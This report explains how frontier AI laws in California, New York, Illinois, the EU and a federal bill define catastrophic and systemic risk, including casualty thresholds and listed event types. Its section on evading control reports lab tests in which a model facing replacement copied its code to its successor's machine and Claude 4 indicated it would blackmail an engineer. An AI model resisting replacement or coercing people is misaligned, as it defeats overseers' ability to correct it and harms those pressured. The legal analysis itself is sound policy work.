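# How Frontier AI Laws Define Catastrophic Risk, Critical Harm and Systemic Risk

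## The laws and the three terms they define

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had each adopted one. Each law's heaviest duties concern one kind of danger, which the law defines. Developers must look for this danger, limit it and report on it to the public or a regulator. The three US states call it "catastrophic risk", and the EU calls it "systemic risk". A third term, "critical harm", still appears in comparisons but comes from an earlier version of New York's law, which the state has since replaced.

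How a law defines catastrophic risk determines most of what a developer has to do. For example, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's current text, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", defined as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they apply if it could, and their use of outside parties to check both. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use inside the company. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk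 is also a violation.

A model that screens job applications might reject thousands of qualified people because of their ethnicity. If this causes no deaths or property damage, the harm is outside New York's term, and the developer has no duty under this law to test for it, write about it or report it. Discrimination law may still apply, since the article leaves duties under other laws unchanged. The EU's term includes harm to fundamental rights, so the same conduct could count there if its scale were large enough.

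A few of the duties in New York's law do not depend on the term. Developers must publish basic facts about every new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report certain deaths and injuries, for example from stolen model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), whether or not the event is catastrophic.

### The four laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, but only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state rewrote in March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027.

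All three are mainly disclosure laws. New York's legislature chose this approach because, according to its findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The law makes publishing these frameworks mandatory. It does not require developers to get a license or state approval for a model before releasing it.

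The EU AI Act is a much broader statute, with separate rules for uses such as AI in hiring or medical devices. Only one part of it concerns the most capable general-purpose models, and that part has applied since August 2025. The Act states the duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the detail. Companies can voluntarily sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk, and "Code of Practice" refers to that chapter in the rest of this report.

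### Which models and which companies

The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications. One modern AI chip, at about 10^15 operations a second, would take about 3,000 years to perform that many, so only a company with a very large cluster of chips can exceed the threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

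A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. In New York, they must publish basic facts about their models, report critical safety incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk, but they need not write a framework or publish risk assessments.

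The EU's category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure this directly, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The EU sets no revenue test.

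Compute is a rough stand-in for danger, but a developer knows the number before training ends, while the model's capabilities become clear only with testing. Compute determines only which companies are covered. Those companies must then look for the risks that fit the law's definition.

### How New York changed its term

New York's law has had two versions, both with the same name and both in article 44-B of the general business law. A reader who looks up the definitions in section 1420 can easily find the wrong version.

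The first text was bill S6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Its central term was "critical harm", which it defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's frontier model in one of two listed ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Such follow-up bills, called chapter amendments, are common in New York. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the original, introduced the amendment as S8828 on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

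The amendment, S8828, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one that copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The new article does not use the term "critical harm."

The duties changed along with the term. S6953-B barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The new article instead requires a developer to describe how it decides whether to deploy and to follow that description, but it doesn't prohibit deployment at any level of risk. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

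The test for who is covered also changed, from spending to revenue. Under the first text, a frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, and a "large developer" was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The first text also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. S8828 dropped the cost test and the separate clause on distillation, and adopted California's revenue threshold.

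On the wording alone, New York's "critical harm" definition seems to have been in force for about a week, but no company has to plan for it now. S6953-B was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it around 20 December 2025, so the ninetieth day fell around 20 March 2026, about a week before she signed the replacement, S8828. S8828 moved the 2025 act's starting date to 1 January 2027, and that change took effect at once. The repeal of the old article takes effect on the same January date, so the old article will not apply for any further period. Until then, New York has no frontier AI duties in force.

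A comparison table is out of date if it gives 100 deaths as New York's threshold or describes the RAISE Act as a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. A quick way to check which version a table describes is to look at its terms. The repealed text uses "large developer" and "safety and security protocol", while the current text uses "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework".

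| Law | Term | Status, early December 2026 | Meaning in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
| New York RAISE Act, current text (S8828) | Catastrophic risk | Signed March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California |
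| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 | As in California |
| New York RAISE Act, earlier text (S6953-B) | Critical harm | Replaced by the act of March 2026 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused in listed ways |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | In application since August 2025 | Large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, including risk to fundamental rights and society; no number |

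### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would put one national law over the three state laws. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

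The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) adopts the state definition with little change. It uses the same term, the same numbers and the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with some rewording of the listed events. But it would define a large frontier developer differently, as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. This would include a heavily funded start-up with few sales, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold excludes.

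The federal bill would attach more consequences to the term, though. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists annual independent audits for large frontier developers. Federally licensed verifiers would also continually assess the very largest, those with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a catastrophic risk was imminent, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and fine developers that disobeyed up to $10 million per violation per day. A misjudged definition mostly leaves a gap in a published document under the state laws, but under this bill it could determine whether the government has the power to stop a model.

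The most disputed part is section 9, on preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. The section would leave in place laws of general application, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and laws protecting minors.

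State legislators from both parties opposed preemption early. On 16 June, when the preemption plan was still part of a wider proposal, more than 200 of them (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One of them, which would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on developers of advanced AI, fits the description of the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that there was no consensus in Congress and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

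Following the midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). If H.R. 9925 has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It may also face a competing proposal. Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework, and not necessarily from Trahan's bipartisan deal.

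On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text still to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The main change concerns preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new approach as "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. A state that wanted its frontier law to cover more kinds of harm, or to set a lower death threshold, would have a much better case under this approach than under the July wording. But it is still unclear whether a state law with a wider definition and lighter duties, for example, would count as "more protective".

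The executive branch has tried to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency lacks that authority. Colorado rewrote its act before any court ruled on the suits against it, so the administration's theory remains untested there. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and neither has displaced SB 53 or the two laws due to start in January.

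## How many deaths and how much damage count

Under the three state laws, a possible harm is severe enough to be a catastrophic risk if it passes either the 50-person or the $1 billion threshold. The EU sets no number, so the counting questions below arise only under the American laws.

Developers mostly apply the thresholds to hypothetical events. A company writing its frontier AI framework has to decide which scenarios could meet a threshold, and it can leave out the rest. A few words in the definition can therefore exclude a whole type of scenario from the company's testing.

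### Deaths and serious injuries

"More than 50" people means 51 or more. New York's repealed definition of critical harm required "one hundred or more", so exactly 100 was enough.

The most natural reading counts the dead and the injured together. An explosion that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 would meet the threshold, as would a gas release that kills nobody and seriously injures 60. Summaries often leave out the injured. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, although the bill also counted serious injuries.

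The thresholds for people harmed and for property damage apply separately. An event that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property is below both, so it does not count.

Neither California's law nor New York's defines "serious injury". If a chemical release put 60 people in hospital and most went home within a week, the statutes give no guidance on whether their injuries would be severe or lasting enough to count. It is also unclear whether severe psychological harm counts. Elsewhere, both laws use narrower phrases. Some reportable incidents require "bodily injury", and developers have 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". Courts often assume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things, which would favor including psychological harm. But "serious injury" appears next to "death" in a definition of catastrophe,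 so a court could as easily conclude that it means grave physical injury.

### Damage to property

Both states define property as "tangible or intangible". Tangible property includes buildings and machines, while intangible property has value but no physical form, such as software, patents or the balance in a bank account. An attack that only erases data can therefore count. California's law covers "damage to, or loss of, property", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

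New York's repealed definition instead covered "damages to rights in money or property" of "at least" $1 billion, so a loss of exactly $1 billion would have counted then but not now. The change from "damages" to "damage" might matter more. In law, "damages" usually means the compensation someone can claim for a loss, while "damage to, or loss of, property" describes what happened to a particular asset.

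Stolen money should count under either wording, since theft is one of the listed events and money is property. Lost income is harder to classify. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a power grid for a week, ruins $200 million of equipment and costs local businesses $3 billion in sales. If only the equipment counts, the damage is far below the threshold. A court could include the lost sales only by treating income that businesses expected to earn as property they already owned. The repealed New York wording, which referred to "rights in money", might have made it easier to count payments already due under a contract, but probably not sales to customers who never came.

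California's drafters may not have meant to change much here. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the same committee's earlier analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, shows that the bill then also covered "rights in money or property". By September the bill had its present wording, but the committee's commentary still described the threshold in the old terms. This is weak evidence of their intent, because the staff may have reused a paragraph from July.

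### Lost share value

Both states exclude falls in share prices. Under New York's section 1423, a drop in what equity is worth is not a form of property damage. California has an almost identical sentence in section 22757.16 of its Business and Professions Code and repeats it in section 1107.2 of its Labor Code, where SB 53's whistleblower protections use the same casualty and damage figures.

For example, if an AI agent broke into a bank and destroyed records worth $300 million, and the bank's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. A fall in the developer's own share price after an accident would not count either.

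Without this exclusion, the word "intangible" could have made the damage threshold very easy to pass. A company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion when its shares fall by 0.1%, which happens on many trading days. But the exclusion covers only equity, not bonds or cryptocurrency, so the theft of $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency could still count.

California's legislature added the exclusion between July and September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the exemptions that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. New York's repealed text had no such clause, and the state adopted one only when it took on the rest of California's definition.

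### The single-incident rule

Deaths must occur in a single event to count together toward a catastrophic risk. Sixty deaths in one event can therefore qualify, but 600 deaths in 600 separate events cannot, even if the same model contributed to all of them. The same rule applies to property damage.

Explosions and gas releases are usually easy to separate into incidents, but cyberattacks are not. Suppose an AI agent, with no human supervising it, breaks into 2,000 firms and costs each of them $600,000 in stolen funds and destroyed data, for a total of $1.2 billion. If the whole campaign is one incident, it passes the $1 billion threshold. If each break-in is a separate incident, none of them counts, because each loss is only 0.06% of the threshold. Neither California's law nor New York's defines "incident", so whether the campaign counts depends on how a developer, and eventually a court,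 groups the break-ins.

Whether the attack counts as one incident or many would depend on how it was carried out. If someone releases a self-spreading program once and it reaches all 2,000 firms within hours, it is natural to call that one incident. If the agent picks its targets one at a time over six months and uses a different weakness each time, it looks much more like 2,000 incidents. Many real campaigns would fall in between, such as when an attacker uses one flaw in a popular program against many customers over several weeks.

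SB 53's drafting history favors the narrow reading. The July 2025 text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would almost certainly have included a campaign against 2,000 firms. The September text kept only "single incident". A developer could argue that the legislature considered campaigns and chose to leave them out. The committee's list of changes made for the bill's opponents supports that argument, since it includes "narrowing and refining various definitions".

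On the other side, SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. It also lists "a cyberattack" as one of its events, and people commonly use that word for a single operation with many victims. These arguments seem strong enough for the law to cover the self-spreading program, but probably not six months of unconnected break-ins.

A developer that adopts the narrow reading could exclude automated fraud or extortion from its risk assessment if the model takes only a modest sum from each of many victims, however large the total. It would still have to consider a model that disables a hospital network or empties one very large account.

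New York's repealed definition of critical harm did not require all losses to come from a single incident, so its wording would have allowed a court to add up losses from many separate events.

A federal draft also briefly left out the single-incident rule. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a wide-ranging proposal for comment before formal introduction (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), kept the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but required only that the harm come "as a result of a frontier model" doing one of the listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, pointed out that the state laws all specify a single incident and the draft did not. Under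 the draft, the 2,000 break-ins would have counted whether they were treated as one incident or many. It also had no equity exclusion.

Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, restored the words "single incident" and the equity exclusion without explanation.

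One practical reason for the rule is that developers need to know which deaths and losses to add together. The June draft set no time limit for counting them, so a model with hundreds of millions of users might pass 50 deaths over several years through unrelated events. California's July 2025 wording would have avoided this problem without excluding campaigns, since unrelated events are not one scheme or course of conduct.

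### Where the figures came from

The thresholds go back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against "critical harm" and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version used the term "hazardous capability", which covered weapons that caused "mass casualties" and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's autonomous criminal conduct.

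By June 2024, SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and applied "mass casualties" to cyberattacks and autonomous crimes as well, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". For cyberattacks, it counted damage from one incident or "over multiple related incidents", and a final category covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The law firm Pillsbury also summarizes the bill's two measures as mass casualties or $500 million in damages.

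Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the parts of his veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticize the $500 million figure or the phrase "mass casualties" in those passages.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and doubled the alternative threshold for damage to more than $1 billion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved of the high threshold because it meant that "only the most dire situations are captured".

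By September, SB 53's casualty threshold had fallen from 100 people to 50, which widened the bill by letting smaller disasters count. The committee listed thirteen ways in which the bill had narrowed since July, but its list does not include this change or a reason for it. The same round of amendments removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", so the final text covers more single sudden disasters but fewer long campaigns.

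| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Damage | How events add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 (later vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones |
| New York S6953-B, 2025 (repealed) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
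| SB 53, final text, and New York S8828 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No single-incident rule |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |

### Comparing the two thresholds

US agencies put a money value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They call this the value of a statistical life and estimate it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of dying. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million.

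At that value, 51 deaths are equivalent to about $700 million, so the casualty threshold is roughly 30% lower than the $1 billion damage threshold. The two would be equal only if a life were valued at $19.6 million. The difference is larger for injuries, because 51 serious injuries also meet the casualty threshold, and agencies value an injury at only a fraction of a death.

Under New York's repealed definition, by contrast, property damage was the easier threshold to reach, because 100 deaths valued at $13.7 million each come to $1.37 billion. California halved the number of people but kept the dollar amount, which made the casualty threshold easier to reach than the property damage one, whether or not anyone there did this calculation.

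### Who can change the figures

In California, only the legislature can change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the law does not require anyone to review them. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The department will therefore consider each year whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold for a frontier model.

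Even for those three definitions, the department can only make recommendations. The July 2025 version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, though not the harm thresholds, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill.

The $1 billion threshold also isn't adjusted for inflation, which doesn't affect the threshold for the number of people. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now, so smaller disasters will gradually meet the definition.

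New York gives its regulator more discretion. Under the New York State Senate's current text, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any updates it recommends to the article, which could include a different death count. The office can also make rules to implement the article, and it might use this power to define "serious injury" or "single incident". It could not change the number 50 by rule, because the statute fixes it.

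The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and development spending, but not lower them or change the harm figures. The Under Secretary would have to aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. The harm figures of 50 people and $1 billion would therefore help decide which companies the law covers, as well as what those companies must look for.

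## The kinds of event that count

Harm falls under the American laws' definition of catastrophic risk only if it comes about in one of three ways, however many people it kills. A frontier model must evade human control, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction. If a water company accidentally poisoned a town by following a model's faulty advice, the harm would not meet the definition.

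The list comes from California's SB 53. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the companion bill to S8828, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat it almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three definitions "virtually identical". Any gap in California's wording is therefore also a gap in the other two states' laws.

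Under SB 53, an event must pass a severity threshold and also be of a listed kind, but some summaries obscure this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the casualty and damage figures as one bullet point and the three kinds of event as three more, joined by "or". Read literally, the list would make expert help with a nerve agent a catastrophic risk even if the agent could harm only five people.

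### Help with weapons

SB 53's weapons clause covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The clause can apply even if a person is in charge throughout. For example, it covers a case where a chemist follows a model's guidance to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. Conventional weapons are not on the list, so even expert help with building a truck bomb falls outside this clause.

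In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the clause by comparing a model with a search engine. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to test how much they could help an untrained person. Within an hour, the students had identified four potential pandemic pathogens, and the chatbots had produced detailed protocols and suggested DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders.

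The committee also cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and the system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. SB 53 probably would not cover that system, because it was a specialized tool and the law applies only to general-purpose models above the computing threshold.

The statute does not define "expert-level". The term most naturally means help as good as an expert would give, but a graduate student in microbiology and a veteran of a state weapons program are both experts with very different knowledge. A developer that uses the veteran's knowledge as its standard will judge fewer models dangerous than one that uses the student's, and both could say they were following the law.

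### Cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight

The crime clause covers conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", in which the victim hands over money because of a lie. The oversight condition comes before both halves of the clause, so it applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes.

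SB 53 does not define "cyberattack" either. The word clearly covers ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays), but less clearly covers copying secret files without damaging anything. Even if that is a cyberattack, it may not reach the damage threshold, because the owner still has the files.

For the four crimes, the test is what the model's conduct would be "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Without this wording, a company could argue that its model has no mental states and so cannot commit a crime that requires intent. A reader made a similar point about the repealed New York text, which took the same approach, in a comment on a post by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

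But developers have to guess what the imagined human was thinking. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant turns off a safety alarm to keep production going, and 60 workers die. A person who did this might have wanted to kill them, known the danger and ignored it, or been grossly careless. California can treat the first two as murder, but the third would be manslaughter at most, which is not on the list of crimes.

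The crime clause also leaves out arson and other destruction of property. If a model wrecked $2 billion of factory equipment that it had permission to operate, the clause would cover the event only if a court considered it a cyberattack.

### Evading control

The control clause covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An agent that copies itself to an outside server, or keeps working after its user tells it to stop, would qualify if enough harm followed. The clause does not require a crime, so it covers some accidents that the crime clause misses. The chemical plant's agent evaded its managers' control when it turned off the alarm if they had told it never to touch the alarm, but probably not if they had given it full discretion to run the plant.

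The Assembly committee gave examples from laboratory tests. In one, an AI model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. In another, researchers let Anthropic's Claude 4 learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. Outside a test, blackmail might also count as extortion under the crime clause. The committee acknowledged that these behaviors came from research settings and that experts disagree about how much danger they indicate.

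It is less clear whether a "jailbreak" counts. In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules, so the developer has lost some control over it. But the statute refers to a model evading control, and here the user does the evading. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also listed misuse separately from evasion. It required developers to test for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of their developers or users, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A jailbreak fits most naturally under misuse, and the final law has no general clause for misuse.

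### New York's repealed list

New York's S6953-B listed only two kinds of event in its definition of critical harm, but one was very broad. According to the New York State Senate's text, it covered conduct by an AI model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" if the same conduct by a human would be a crime under the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It also covered soliciting, aiding or abetting such a crime. Arson and reckless manslaughter would both have qualified, so the chemical plant accident could have counted if it had harmed at least 100 people.

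This definition required conduct that either involved a CBRN weapon or was both autonomous and criminal. Mowshowitz summarized it more broadly, as requiring an act that was autonomous, involved a CBRN weapon, or was a crime.

Under the earlier definition, a crime committed by any AI model could be a critical harm if a large developer's frontier model had caused or materially enabled the harm. For example, if someone used a frontier model to build a small AI hacking tool that then attacked a power grid on its own, the attack could have qualified. Under the current laws, a frontier model itself must do one of the listed things.

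The other kind of event was the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon, and the model's help did not have to be expert-level. The definition had no separate clause for evading control. S6953-B mentioned evasion only in its testing duties, which required developers to examine whether a model could evade control in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A model's escape would therefore have counted only if the model went on to commit a crime or contribute to a CBRN weapon. This condition might have excluded little, because so many harmful acts are crimes of at least gross negligence.

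### The FRONTIER Act's list

The July text of the federal bill from the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the three clauses, with three changes. The weapons clause adds "cyber weapon" and replaces the state laws' "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". The crime clause drops "supervision", leaving "no meaningful human oversight or intervention".

Adding cyber weapons to the weapons clause has the largest effect. The clause doesn't require the model to act autonomously, so a model that helps a human attacker build a cyber weapon would count, just as one that helps someone build a biological weapon does. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". The term would surely cover ransomware written to disable hospitals, but probably not a list of stolen passwords or a convincing phishing email, even though attackers often use these to break into systems.

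Changing "expert-level" to "not publicly available" could make the clause wider or narrower. The new wording would cover an unpublished correction to one step of a chemical process, even if the advice was simple, but would exclude excellent advice that anyone could find in a textbook.

A company could also argue that a chatbot open to everyone gives only "publicly available" assistance. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would remove most commercial models from the clause. The definition also excludes public information only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so an answer available only from chatbots would not qualify for the exclusion.

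### One attack under each text

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a network that several hospitals share. The criminal chooses the target, tells the model to find a way in, reads its reports and approves each stage. The model finds a previously unknown flaw, writes ransomware that exploits it, and releases the ransomware on the criminal's order. The hospitals lose their records and monitoring systems for days, and 60 patients die because treatment comes too late. Assume the model contributed enough to the deaths to satisfy the rules on causation.

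SB 53 appears to leave this attack out. The attack caused more than 50 deaths in one incident, and ransomware is a cyberattack. But the law counts cyberattacks, murder and extortion only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the criminal oversaw this attack throughout. The weapons clause doesn't apply because ransomware is not a CBRN weapon, nor does the control clause, because the model did what its user wanted.

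The attack would not have counted under New York's repealed definition, because 60 is below the threshold of 100. If another 40 patients had been seriously injured, the result would have depended on how a court read the words about aiding and abetting. Nobody can aid a crime unless someone else commits it, which suggests that the legislature expected some cases to involve a human criminal. A court could have treated the model's help as the relevant conduct and found that no human intervened while the model was giving it. A developer would have replied that "no meaningful human intervention" was a separate requirement and that the criminal intervened at every stage. On that reading, the aiding and abetting words would apply only to a model that helped a criminal on its own initiative, which is possible but seems rare.

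The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the attack. The ransomware is a cyber weapon by any ordinary definition, and the model's help was not publicly available because nobody else knew of the flaw. The case for covering the attack would be weaker if the model had reused published code, or had guided the criminal through the network with standard administrative software without writing any malware. These answers depend on the July wording, which the sponsors may have changed in the updated version.

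The EU's Code of Practice would probably also cover a model that can find unknown software flaws and write ransomware for hospital networks, whether or not a person directs it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists offensive cyber capabilities among the four categories of risk that the Code requires companies to give particular attention.

| Text | Would the attack count? | Main reason |
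|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the current New York and Illinois laws | Probably not | A person oversaw the attack |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | No, but only because of the number of deaths | It covered assistance with cyberattacks, but required more than 100 people dead or seriously injured |
| New York S6953-B (repealed) | Not with 60 deaths alone; arguable with 40 serious injuries as well | It covered aiding and abetting, but also required "no meaningful human intervention" |
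| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably | The model helped to make a cyber weapon |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | Cyber offence is one of its four specified risks |

### How much oversight is "meaningful"

Whether SB 53 covers an attack like this depends on how closely the attacker is involved. The clause requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so any one of the three excludes an attack. A criminal who only watches the model's progress on a screen, ready to stop it, is supervising but not intervening. New York's repealed text mentioned only intervention, so it could have covered an attack that someone watched without intervening. The FRONTIER Act omits "supervision" but keeps "oversight", which largely overlaps with it.

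If the criminal had told the model to extort money from the hospitals and then left it unsupervised, the attack would probably fit, because giving an order is different from overseeing how it is carried out. The case would be clearer still if the criminal had asked the model only to make money and it had attacked hospitals without being told to.

Many attacks will fall between these cases and one in which a person approves every stage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, while people chose the targets and made some of the main decisions. Such a campaign could count as unsupervised if "meaningful" refers to the share of the work that humans do, but not if it refers to control over important decisions. The second reading seems closer to ordinary usage, because a manager who approves a project at each stage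 oversees it even if employees do nearly all the work. The campaign might not have met the severity thresholds in any case, since spying usually copies information without destroying it.

California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could instead argue that an attacker's oversight is never "meaningful" because human oversight is supposed to prevent harm. The statute uses "oversight" in this protective sense elsewhere, when it requires developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". On this reading, the hospital attack would count because nobody was overseeing the model to protect the patients.

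However, under this reading, nearly every crime involving a model would meet the condition, because people who supervise a theft or a murder almost never do so to prevent it. The clause also contains the words "intervention" and "supervision", which do not suggest a protective purpose. A court would probably prefer a reading under which human direction affects whether the condition is met.

Oddly, under that reading, if two criminals used the same model to release the same ransomware and caused the same number of deaths, only the attack by the criminal who paid less attention would fit the definition.

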